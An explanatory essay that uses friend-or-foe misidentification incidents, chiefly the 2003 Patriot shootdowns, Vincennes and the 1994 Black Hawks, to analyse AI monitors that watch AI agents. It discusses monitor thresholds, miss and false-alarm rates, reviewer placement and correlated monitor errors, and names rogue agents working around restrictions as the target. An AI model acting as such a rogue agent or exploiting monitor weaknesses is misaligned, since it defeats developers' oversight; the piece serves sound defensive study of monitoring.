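# What Friend-or-Foe Misidentification Teaches About AI Systems That Monitor Other AIs

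## What do friend-or-foe identification and AI monitoring have in common?

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio system that armed forces use to recognise their own aircraft and ships. A radar station sends a coded challenge, equipment on a friendly aircraft answers it, and the answer appears on the radar screen beside the aircraft's echo. IFF is one part of combat identification, the process of deciding what a detected object is and whose side it is on. That process also draws on other sensors, flight behaviour and reports. Mistaking an enemy for a friend lets the enemy through, while mistaking a friend for an enemy can lead to fratricide, or friendly fire, which is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

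AI developers now face a similar task. They give long jobs to AI agents, which are models that run commands, edit files and send messages with little supervision, and they use AI monitors to watch these agents. A monitor is an AI model or classifier that reads another AI's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, and flags suspected misconduct. It is meant to catch rogue agents, which take actions their operators have forbidden or would not authorise, whatever the cause. In both fields, real targets are rare, many harmless cases resemble them, time is often short, and a person has to decide whether to trust the machine's output. Air defence crews have been making that decision for decades, and investigators have examined some of their worst mistakes in detail.

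### Challenge, reply, display

The problem of identifying aircraft arose with radar, which could detect them at night, through cloud and at distances far too great for anyone to read their markings. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) reports that radar's inventors immediately saw the need for a way to tell whose aircraft they had detected.

An IFF system consists of an interrogator, which works alongside the radar, and a transponder, a radio in the aircraft that replies automatically to the right signal. When the radar picks something up, the interrogator transmits a challenge in the same direction at 1,030 MHz. In the older modes, the challenge is a pair of short pulses, and the gap between them determines which kind of reply the transponder sends: 3 microseconds for Mode 1 (a general code, often for the mission), 5 for Mode 2 (the individual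 airframe), and 8 for Mode 3 (shared with civilian air traffic control).

The transponder replies at 1,090 MHz in all directions. Two framing pulses, 20.3 microseconds apart, mark the beginning and end of the reply. Between them are up to twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which allows 2¹² = 4,096 codes. The interrogator uses the direction its antenna was pointing to identify which aircraft replied. *Identification Equipment*, a chapter of a US Navy training manual, describes how a coded symbol then appears on the operator's radar scope.

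Anyone who knows this format can send a challenge or fake a reply. Mode 4, which only verifies friends, therefore adds encryption. Its challenge opens with four synchronising pulses, and up to 32 more carry an encrypted word. If the transponder's computer finds the word valid, the transponder returns three pulses after a coded delay. Otherwise, it ignores the challenge. Aviation Today (2019) reported that US and NATO authorities required Mode 5 to replace Mode 4 by 30 June 2020.

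A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the absence of a reply is much harder to interpret. Under the Navy manual, operators class an aircraft that does not respond as either "unknown" or "hostile", and the choice matters a great deal.

A friendly aircraft may fail to answer a challenge for many reasons. Its transponder may have failed without the crew knowing. It may carry the wrong code. Mode 4 codes changed once a day, so an aircraft with the previous day's code would not answer a valid challenge. Some allied aircraft had no compatible equipment, and some crews switched theirs off. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that in the Vietnam War they turned off their transponders on entering enemy airspace because they feared that replying to a challenge would reveal their position. The fault can also lie with the challenger. The UK Ministry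 of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) records that when a US Patriot missile battery shot down the Tornado in 2003, the aircraft's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew and the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded.

So IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but not that it is hostile. A missing reply makes a hostile aircraft somewhat more likely, by an amount that depends on how many friendly aircraft also fail to reply. The odds also depend on which aircraft are in the area. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that where the United States has overwhelming air superiority, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, and a missing reply will probably not justify firing.

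Engineers have since removed one cause of silence. Mode 5 includes a last challenge before weapons release, which can draw a reply even from a transponder on standby. In a 2013 exercise, the Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis ships could not yet make full use of this challenge, according to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office. No challenge can get a reply from a broken transponder or an aircraft without one.

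### Judging by behaviour

Because a missing reply is only weak evidence that an object is hostile, air defenders also judge the object by how it moves. Successive radar fixes form a track, which a computer can use to calculate speed, height, heading and rate of climb or descent. Operators or software then compare the track with how friendly aircraft are supposed to move and how known threats tend to move.

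*JP 3-01*, the US armed forces' joint doctrine on countering air and missile threats, distinguishes two ways of identifying aircraft. Positive identification relies on evidence such as an IFF reply, a visual sighting or an electronic signature. Procedural identification relies on conduct, specifically whether an aircraft keeps to the routes, altitudes, headings and times that planners assign to friendly aircraft. Defenders assume an aircraft is friendly as long as it does. If it breaks the rules and nothing else identifies it, they may assume it is hostile.

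The second assumption is the weak one, because friends break rules. The Office of Technology Assessment found that during the 1991 Gulf War there were numerous violations of the US Army's air defence areas but no ground-to-air fratricides, because the Patriot batteries were under a standing order not to fire at aircraft. As a result, Patriot played essentially no part in defence against aircraft.

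More sensors help identify aircraft, but only to a degree. A jet engine's spinning blades shift the frequency of a radar echo in a pattern that identifies the type of engine, but different aircraft can share an engine type, as the civilian Boeing 757 and the military C-17 transport do. Early-warning aircraft can sometimes track an enemy fighter from takeoff, but once it passes behind a mountain or close to a friendly aircraft, operators can no longer tell from the radar which aircraft is the enemy. *JWP 3-63*, a UK air defence doctrine withdrawn in 2019, acknowledged that there was no guaranteed way to identify aircraft at the range at which electronic sensors detect them.

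The two routes also overlap. Patriot's software classified an object as a hostile missile by its flight profile and other characteristics, and the Ministry of Defence lists the lack of an IFF reply among them. A dead transponder therefore fails to provide proof of friendship and also counts toward a hostile classification, which is supposed to be the other source of evidence.

At the end of the process, each track gets a label, such as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The response then depends on a threshold, the level of suspicion at which a detector raises an alert or acts. US commanders set this threshold with three standing orders. Under "weapons free", units may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or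 when directly ordered. The same unknown aircraft is therefore a permitted target under weapons free but not under weapons tight.

### What an AI monitor does

A monitor starts with a record of what an agent was asked to do and what it did. The record may include the agent's tool calls (the commands it issued to other software), their results, and the agent's final output. Some developers also give the monitor the agent's reasoning, the text a model writes before its final answer.

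The monitor then has to judge the run against its task, which is closer to procedural identification than to an IFF challenge. Changing the permissions on a file may be what the user wanted, or it may be the first step in getting around a restriction, and the command looks the same either way. Without the task and the rules, a monitor has little basis for telling the two apart.

Many monitors return a score for how suspicious the run looks, and the developer chooses the threshold above which it becomes an alert. Others return a plain verdict. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors in two formats. In one, the model answered only whether misbehaviour was present, and in the other it also had to quote the evidence for any accusation. Quoted evidence gives the reviewer, the person who decides what to do about an alert, something to check. An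 alert may go to a reviewer first, or software may block the agent's next action at once.

Laid side by side, the two chains look like this.

| Part of the chain | Air defence | AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What is under watch | Aircraft | Agent run |
| Proof of identity | Transponder reply | Credentials |
| Judgement from behaviour | Track classification | Monitor score |
| Threshold for action | Weapons free, tight or hold | Score that triggers an alert or a block |
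| Person who decides | Operator | Reviewer |
| Final action | Missile launch | Shutdown of the agent |

This analogy still needs testing, because two systems can have matching parts that fail for different reasons. The transponder and the credentials are the weakest match. An enemy bomber should have no valid code, whereas a rogue agent is often the developer's own and has every password it was issued. The final actions also differ, since a developer can usually restart an agent that was stopped by mistake, but no one can undo shooting down an aircraft.

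### Four outcomes

Any detector of this kind has four possible outcomes, two correct and two wrong. A hit is a real threat that the system flags (not a missile strike). A miss is a real threat that goes unflagged, or that someone flags and someone else dismisses. A false alarm is a harmless case flagged as a threat, and a correct pass is a harmless case left alone. In air defence, a false alarm can lead to fratricide if the crew acts on it. With an AI monitor, it more often interrupts a job and wastes some of the reviewer's time.

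Yang and colleagues measure monitors with two rates:

- miss rate = misses ÷ (hits + misses)
- false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct passes)

The miss rate is the share of runs containing misbehaviour that a monitor fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. The benchmark has 1,505 runs of each kind, in matched pairs. A monitor that missed 301 of the bad runs would have a miss rate of 20%, however many harmless runs it flagged. Either rate is close to useless without the other, because a monitor that flagged every run would have a miss rate of zero and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

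Lowering the threshold catches more real threats but also flags more harmless cases. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off in most of the models they tested. *JP 3-01* leaves the same trade-off to the commander, who may accept weaker identification and a higher risk of friendly fire when a single missed attacker could carry a weapon of mass destruction. A better detector can reduce both kinds of error at once.

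These rates describe only the monitor. If a reviewer dismisses a correct alert, the overall system misses the threat even though the monitor detected it. Neither rate gives the share of alerts that are correct, because that also depends on how rare real threats are.

### In the loop and on the loop

How much a person can correct depends on their role in the control process. Hawley, a psychologist with more than 35 years' experience working with US Army air defence systems, distinguishes two arrangements in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Under in-the-loop control, people make all or most of the decisions, and the machine acts only with their approval. Under on-the-loop control, the machine runs the process by itself while a person supervises and intervenes when necessary.

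Patriot offers both. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator who does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time, therefore prevents a launch in the first mode but allows one in the second. Hawley adds that automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. A supervisor also sees the situation largely through the machine's own displays, so the information available for catching an error may already contain that error.

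The same choice exists for AI monitors. A developer can require a reviewer's approval before shutting an agent down, or can let the monitor stop the agent unless a reviewer objects. This choice concerns who controls the response to an alert, whereas "human in the loop" commonly refers to a person who approves an agent's own actions. The reviewer's options also depend on when the monitor checks. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents checks runs after the fact, although faster processing could eventually allow checks before an action. After the fact, a reviewer can contain or undo the damage but cannot refuse the action.

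## How did Patriot batteries come to shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on the night of 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Three airmen died. A Patriot crew chose to fire on the Tornado. The battery that shot down the F/A-18 was in automatic mode and launched by itself, seconds after an officer gave an order that he may have meant only as a precaution. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar after mistaking it for an enemy radar.

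Patriot was sent to Iraq to stop tactical ballistic missiles, the short-range rockets that Iraq could fire at troops and bases. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, it had no assigned role against aircraft, though it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's own transmissions. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Board counted eight successes and one probable success. But as Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, US units made only eleven engagements in the whole campaign, so two of them, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

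A battery's crew fights from a cabin on the back of a truck, where two soldiers sit at radar screens. A battalion command post collects tracks from several batteries and sends them orders. Patriot's software classifies each track as an aircraft or a particular kind of missile and displays it as a symbol, and in both shootdowns it displayed the wrong one.

### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. At 2:48 a.m. local time it had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF challenge, got no reply and fired. The Patriot missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly. In its summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, the Ministry of Defence accepts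 that the crew followed the rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles.

The wrong symbol came from the classification criteria in Patriot's computer, which were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available around the world. A Tornado descending towards its base happened to fit them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. But *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of the operator's role in air defence, explains that such systems look for a range of flight profiles because a precise one would miss a missile that flew slightly slower than expected or came in at a different angle. This is the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms, but the Army's criteria may have been broader than it needed, since much of the range covered missiles from the arsenals of countries other than Iraq.

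The inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before engine start and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault either. Yet investigators found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any challenge during the mission. They thought a power supply failure was the most likely explanation, and found that some power failures might not show up in the cockpit. The RAF had procedures for flying with a failed IFF system, but a crew could follow them only if it knew about the failure.

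The battery had no codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, and this also contributed to the shootdown. It may have mattered less than the fault on the aircraft, because a power failure that disabled Mode 4 could have disabled Mode 1 too.

The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry suspected that this had made it harder to get the missing codes. Without the equipment, the crew also could not see the wider air picture, which would probably have helped it recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Tornado was keeping to the published speeds and heights for its return, but those procedures did not allow for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

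Accounts disagree on how long the crew had to decide whether to fire. The inquiry says about one minute, while Hawley says less than ten seconds, though they may be counting from different moments. The inquiry also found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had held its fire. Waiting was a realistic option if the crew had a minute, but much harder if it had only ten seconds.

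The crew's training pushed it towards firing. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises concentrated on generic threats, with too little on recognising false alarms. *Meaning-less Human Control* quotes Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, which describes the person who made the decision to fire as a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. The British inquiry called the crew fully trained. Both descriptions can be true, because a crew could meet the training standard with little experience.

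US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, which had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry, however, listed eight contributory factors, five of them concerning Patriot. In Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton argues that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the shootdown. That is hard to reconcile with the inquiry's finding about Mode 4. The software's broad criteria made a mistake possible, but this one also depended on the transponder not responding and the crew firing before the track changed.

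### The F-16

On 24 March, a day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at it. Central Command reported that the missile damaged the radar and that there were no US casualties, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Some later accounts describe worse damage, and *Meaning-less Human Control* states that the pilot destroyed the whole battery.

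It is unclear how close the battery came to firing. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the battery had locked on in preparation for a launch, whereas Central Command mentioned only the lock. The Defense Science Board says the attackers believed the battery was an enemy missile system.

A radar lock is ambiguous to a pilot in much the same way as a missing IFF reply is to a battery. In Iraq, a lock could come from an enemy about to fire or from a friendly Patriot battery. A history by Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, describes allied aircrews dropping chaff (material that confuses radar), manoeuvring hard and calling early-warning aircraft to get a Patriot battery to break its lock. The F-16 pilot instead fired an anti-radiation missile, a weapon Patriot crews had been on guard against, at a battery on the same side.

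FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* reported that Central Command called the Tornado and F-16 incidents "separate and distinct", although it was considering procedural changes. The incidents did have different mechanisms, but in each case someone saw a sign of attack, had no quick and reliable way to check who was behind it, and fired in self-defence.

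### The F/A-18 and the order to make ready

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before it fired again. According to Hawley, they kept Patriot in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could still detect and classify a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Just after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying south from a bombing mission over Baghdad. Lieutenant Nathan White was in one of them, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Their route crossed the Karbala Gap, a chokepoint on the way to Baghdad where a Patriot battalion had moved up to protect advancing troops. According to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), intelligence briefings had predicted heavy missile attacks there with chemical warheads. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had spent time with the battalion before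 and during the invasion.

CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses US military operations, reconstructed what the systems showed. An E-3 early-warning aircraft tracked both jets and reported them as friendly. Patriot also tracked them, but classified them as unknown and did not match its tracks to those from the E-3. The Patriot operator had access to information identifying the jets as friendly but was not monitoring it.

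The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts Central Command's summary of what happened next. One Patriot battery detected what it took for an Iraqi ballistic missile and told the command post, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were the target. According to the summary, each report made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same hostile missile.

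The two batteries' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. They used the same kind of equipment, and the command post had already accepted the first report by the time the second battery reported. Two AI monitors built on the same model could likewise agree because both make the same mistake.

The battalion's tactical director, the officer running the air battle, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Patriot was still in automatic mode and already had a track that it classed as a ballistic missile heading for ground it was defending. It had not fired only because no launcher was ready. The order made one ready, and a few seconds later Patriot fired and killed White.

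Standby was meant to give people time to question the machine's judgement, but CNA found that the operator did not examine the track data before switching the batteries to operate. Riggs reports that one tab on the console would have shown whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The interceptors launched before anyone could check it.

Accounts differ on whether the tactical director meant to fire. Hawley says that he only wanted to prepare, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what that meant. However, NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation as saying that command-post staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", so they ordered the battery to launch status. If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because the director meant the command as "prepare" and the system treated it as "fire".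 If the staff did intend to fire, clearer controls would not have saved White, because the staff would still have needed a reason to doubt the track.

A battery about 100 miles farther south found such a reason, according to Riggs's unnamed Army sources. Its screens first showed the other F/A-18 as an unknown target, then as a second ballistic missile, and the crew received orders to launch. Because the battery was farther away, its officers had more time. They held their fire and examined the flight data, and the second jet survived.

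### A misidentified aircraft, or a missile that was never there?

According to Central Command's summary, the operators mistook White's jet for a missile, but the summary doesn't explain why. CNA agrees that Patriot misclassified the aircraft, and Hawley used the same word in 2007. Ten years later, in *Patriot Wars*, he wrote instead that Patriot had a false track, which was neither a missile nor White's aircraft. By this account, investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar.

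The interceptor in Hawley's account was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it directly. Near the predicted intercept point, it switches on its own seeker to find the target. This one searched for a ballistic missile that didn't exist and found an F/A-18 nearby. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that it had engaged an aircraft. Riggs's sources say that the crew's radar showed a destroyed ballistic missile and that the soldiers celebrated.

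The distinction affects what could have prevented White's death. If Patriot mislabelled a real echo from the jet, the crew might have caught the mistake by checking the track's speed or matching it with the E-3's friendly track. If the track was pure interference, its data could have looked like a missile's, and an IFF challenge would have gone unanswered even if the jet's transponder was working, because there was no aircraft where the challenge was aimed. In that case the crew needed to know that its radar could display missiles that didn't exist.

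It had grounds to suspect this. While the battalion was still in Kuwait, Riggs repeatedly saw false missile tracks on its screens. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!", and soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly fired at a Navy F-18. The battalion reported the false tracks to higher command, but Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them for training. According to an internal Army document that Riggs cites, a Patriot battery in Jordan had run into the same problem before the war, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

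These reports make Hawley's later version plausible but do not confirm it. Before the invasion, Riggs saw both false tracks with nothing behind them and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. His sources also say that the track on 2 April looked more convincing than any of the earlier false tracks. But his article is inconsistent about the Tornado's false label, giving it as cruise missile in one place and ballistic missile in another. The UK inquiry, which had witness statements from both countries, says the label was anti-radiation missile. Better evidence may not exist, because Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working.

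The following day, the display at the battery that had fired at White showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Riggs's sources believe those tracks were friendly aircraft too.

### Who or what was to blame?

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight. He argues that the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted in the F/A-18 case, as it had in the Tornado case.

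The Defense Science Board looked beyond the crews and identified three shortfalls. One was in IFF, where Mode 4 had performed very poorly. The Board said this was no surprise, since many training exercises had shown the same result, and was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. With 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units in the war, even a very rare failure could cause a shootdown. IFF failure explains the loss of the Tornado better than the loss of the F/A-18, which the E-3 had already identified as friendly.

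Patriot batteries also lacked a shared picture of the air. The Board found that the communication links and the software for matching tracks were missing, and that a battery could be "very much alone", although military planners tended to assume that Patriot, early-warning aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships routinely exchanged tracks and worked out which ones referred to the same object. The Tornado's attackers lacked the equipment to connect to the wider network. The F/A-18's attackers had more information available but did not put it together, so better links would have solved only part of their problem.

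The Board's last criticism was that the Army ran Patriot under a largely automatic protocol and operators learned to trust the software. That protocol would have suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but many of the aircraft over Iraq were friendly, and the Board wanted operators to have more control over what a battery did. CNA adds that commanders had other chances to prevent the F/A-18's loss long before the launch. For instance, they could have set up return corridors for aircraft or made sure that the E-3 and Patriot crews were working towards a common picture.

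Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s. Its designers expected it to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among far more objects that it could confuse, and when it entered service in 1984 the Army advised crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, engagements with Iraq's Scud missiles moved too fast for operators to control each step, so crews switched Patriot to automatic. This seemed to work, and the Army became confident in the system. Over the following years, it used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley believes that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated, whatever the official rules on human control.

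Hawley says he foresaw the danger. In 1992, while working on an Army project on automated command and control, he wrote an unpublished paper, "The Human Side of Automation", which summarised existing research on how people supervise machines and applied it to air defence. He urged the people developing Patriot and its training to be cautious with automatic mode but, by his own account, didn't persuade them. After the shootdowns he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A warrant officer on the investigating team later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

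"Everything" is an overstatement, because a paper about human behaviour could predict that crews would trust a faulty classification, but could hardly predict radar interference or communications equipment stuck in transit. The account of the warning also comes mainly from Hawley himself. His broader point has better support, because a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers assumed that operators would catch these mistakes, and nobody tested whether they could.

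Hawley's own profession missed the problem, as the Army's commanders had. His 2007 report reviewed some twenty years of assessments under MANPRINT, the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. It found that specialists had kept studying controls and display symbols while the operator's job changed from running the system to supervising it. When tests exposed human errors, people involved in the programme often attributed them to training problems that could be fixed later, but most of those problems were never fixed.

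### Patriot loses its authority to fire

Patriot units belonged to the Army but operated under the Air Force's control. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controlling authority specifically approved the target. Crews could no longer fire on their own judgement, as the crew that shot down the Tornado had, and the decision moved to people who could see more of the sky.

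Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission and wait for an answer, so in Hawley's judgement the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Similarly, if a developer reacted to a serious false alarm by removing an AI monitor's power to stop agents, there would be fewer wrongful stops but a slower response to a real rogue agent.

Patriot did not fire again during the campaign. This left the troops it had been protecting more exposed, but Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, which Hawley attributes to luck. In 2017 he reported that similar restrictions were still in force.

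## Why has misidentification recurred in other forces and systems?

Some of Patriot's problems in 2003 were specific to that system, such as its very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. But crews using different equipment have made the same mistake. In 1988 an American cruiser shot down an airliner while the ship's computers were correctly recording that the airliner was climbing. In 1994 two fighter pilots flew past friendly helicopters to look at them and misidentified them as enemy helicopters. In 2024 a cruiser's crew fired at friendly jets without knowing that the ship's IFF was faulty.

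### USS Stark and USS Vincennes

In the late 1980s the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf while Iran and Iraq attacked merchant ships. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly fired two missiles into the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. Stark had detected the jet but did not fire at it.

The Navy then revised its rules of engagement. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) records that, under the new rules, commanders did not have to be shot at before responding and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships.

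Let *p* be the chance that a contact is hostile, *M* the harm from a miss and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Firing looks like the less harmful choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which simplifies to *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). The threshold for firing is therefore 50% if the two errors are equally bad, but falls to 10% if a miss is nine times worse.

Commanders knew from the attack on USS Stark how bad the consequences of a missed threat could be, but the false alarms they had experienced were much milder. On 8 June 1988, USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight approaching Dubai. The flight turned as directed and nearly hit another airliner. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested, and the American embassy sent a letter of apology.

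Less than a month later, on 3 July, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Civilian and military aircraft both used the airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Intelligence had warned of a possible attack around the Fourth of July weekend. The airliner was 27 minutes late and was flying towards the ship.

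Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles. Soon after the airliner took off, an operator challenged it and briefly received a Mode 2 code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had set his equipment to listen at the range of the airfield, and the setting did not follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand. Weather conditions were also carrying radio signals unusually far. The airliner was sending an ordinary civilian code, but the operator announced an F-14 and the crew kept that identification.

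When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the sailor coordinating track information began reporting that it was descending. The ship's tapes show that it climbed steadily until two missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people on board. The large screens in front of Captain Will Rogers could not show altitude in real time. His air-warfare adviser had a console that could, but passed on the report without checking it. The adviser told investigators that he knew the people reporting to him were reliable and "had no reason to doubt them".

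The inquiry never established why the crew thought the aircraft was descending. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure what is happening misreads data that don't fit. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a more mechanical explanation. Aegis had labelled the airliner track 4474, then adopted the number used by another ship, USS Sides, and given 4474 to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet. However, the information coordinator repeated his report as the aircraft got closer, so the swapped number fully explains the mistake only if he was reading the wrong track too. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) mentions another possibility, that the crew mistook the falling range for a falling altitude.

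Senior officers disagreed about whether the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. He wrote that Rogers had every right to suspect the contact until someone proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came". On this view, the low threshold for suspicion did more harm than the misread altitude.

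But Rogers had been ready to engage at 20 miles, when he already believed the aircraft was an F-14, and had waited because it was not giving off a fighter's radar signals. By the time he fired, the aircraft was much closer and he had heard that it was diving. That gives some support to Crist, although the shorter range alone might have been enough to make Rogers fire.

David Carlson, the captain of the nearby Sides, saw the contact climbing steadily with no sign of an F-14's radar, and correctly concluded that it was an airliner. He didn't tell Vincennes, because he assumed that its Aegis system was giving the crew a better picture than he had.

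### The Black Hawks

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s were searching the no-fly zone over northern Iraq when they detected two slow-moving aircraft. These were US Army Black Hawk helicopters carrying military officers from four countries, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. The F-15s shot both down, killing all 26 people aboard.

The Air Force's accident board attributed part of the failure to mismatched IFF codes. The helicopters were inside the zone but still sending the Mode 1 code meant for outside it. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's audit agency, found that the mismatch did not explain the missing replies. According to the F-15 pilots' account of their settings, some of their challenges should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever the code. Nobody has determined why the F-15s reported no replies in either mode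 while an early-warning aircraft was receiving both from the helicopters.

The lead pilot may have received a friendly reply. On the day of the shootdown, he said that his first challenge had produced a positive response in Mode 4, the encrypted mode. Nine days later, he told the board that the response had lasted only a second and attributed it to a system anomaly. But the crew of the Vincennes had labeled an airliner a fighter because of one brief reply. In each case, the crew gave weight to the evidence that matched what it expected. The F-15 pilots expected no friendly aircraft, because fighters were supposed to search the zone before anyone else entered.

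The pilots' orders required them to identify the helicopters by eye. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds and his wingman for two or three. The board concluded that, at their speed, height and distance, the pilots probably could not have seen the markings. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks mounted on stub wings, and the pilots mistook the helicopters for Hinds, a Soviet design that carries weapons in the same place. The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm the identification, and the wingman did not say that he had been unable to make one.

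The visual check made the pilots more confident without giving them much new information. The lead pilot told GAO that he had seen no Iraqi flag and assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. Their location was a reason to suspect them before he looked, and it applied equally to any friendly helicopter there.

The early-warning crew could have corrected him. They knew that the Black Hawks had entered the zone, and the fighter pilots twice reported unknown contacts to them, but nobody on board told the pilots about the helicopters. The Black Hawk crews could not hear these exchanges because they were using a different radio frequency. The daily flight schedule did not help either, because it listed the helicopters' flying times only as "as required".

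### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles fired by Houthi forces in Yemen. Late on 21 December (GMT), Gettysburg mistook two F/A-18s coming in to land on the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at them. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the first missile destroyed one jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but didn't fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

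The ship's IFF had been failing on and off. Sailors told investigators that it displayed out-of-date information, did not always show Mode 5 replies and sometimes failed to match its data with other sensors. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been unreliable and was down for about three hours that evening. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. They saw the jets as unknown contacts. The investigation blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

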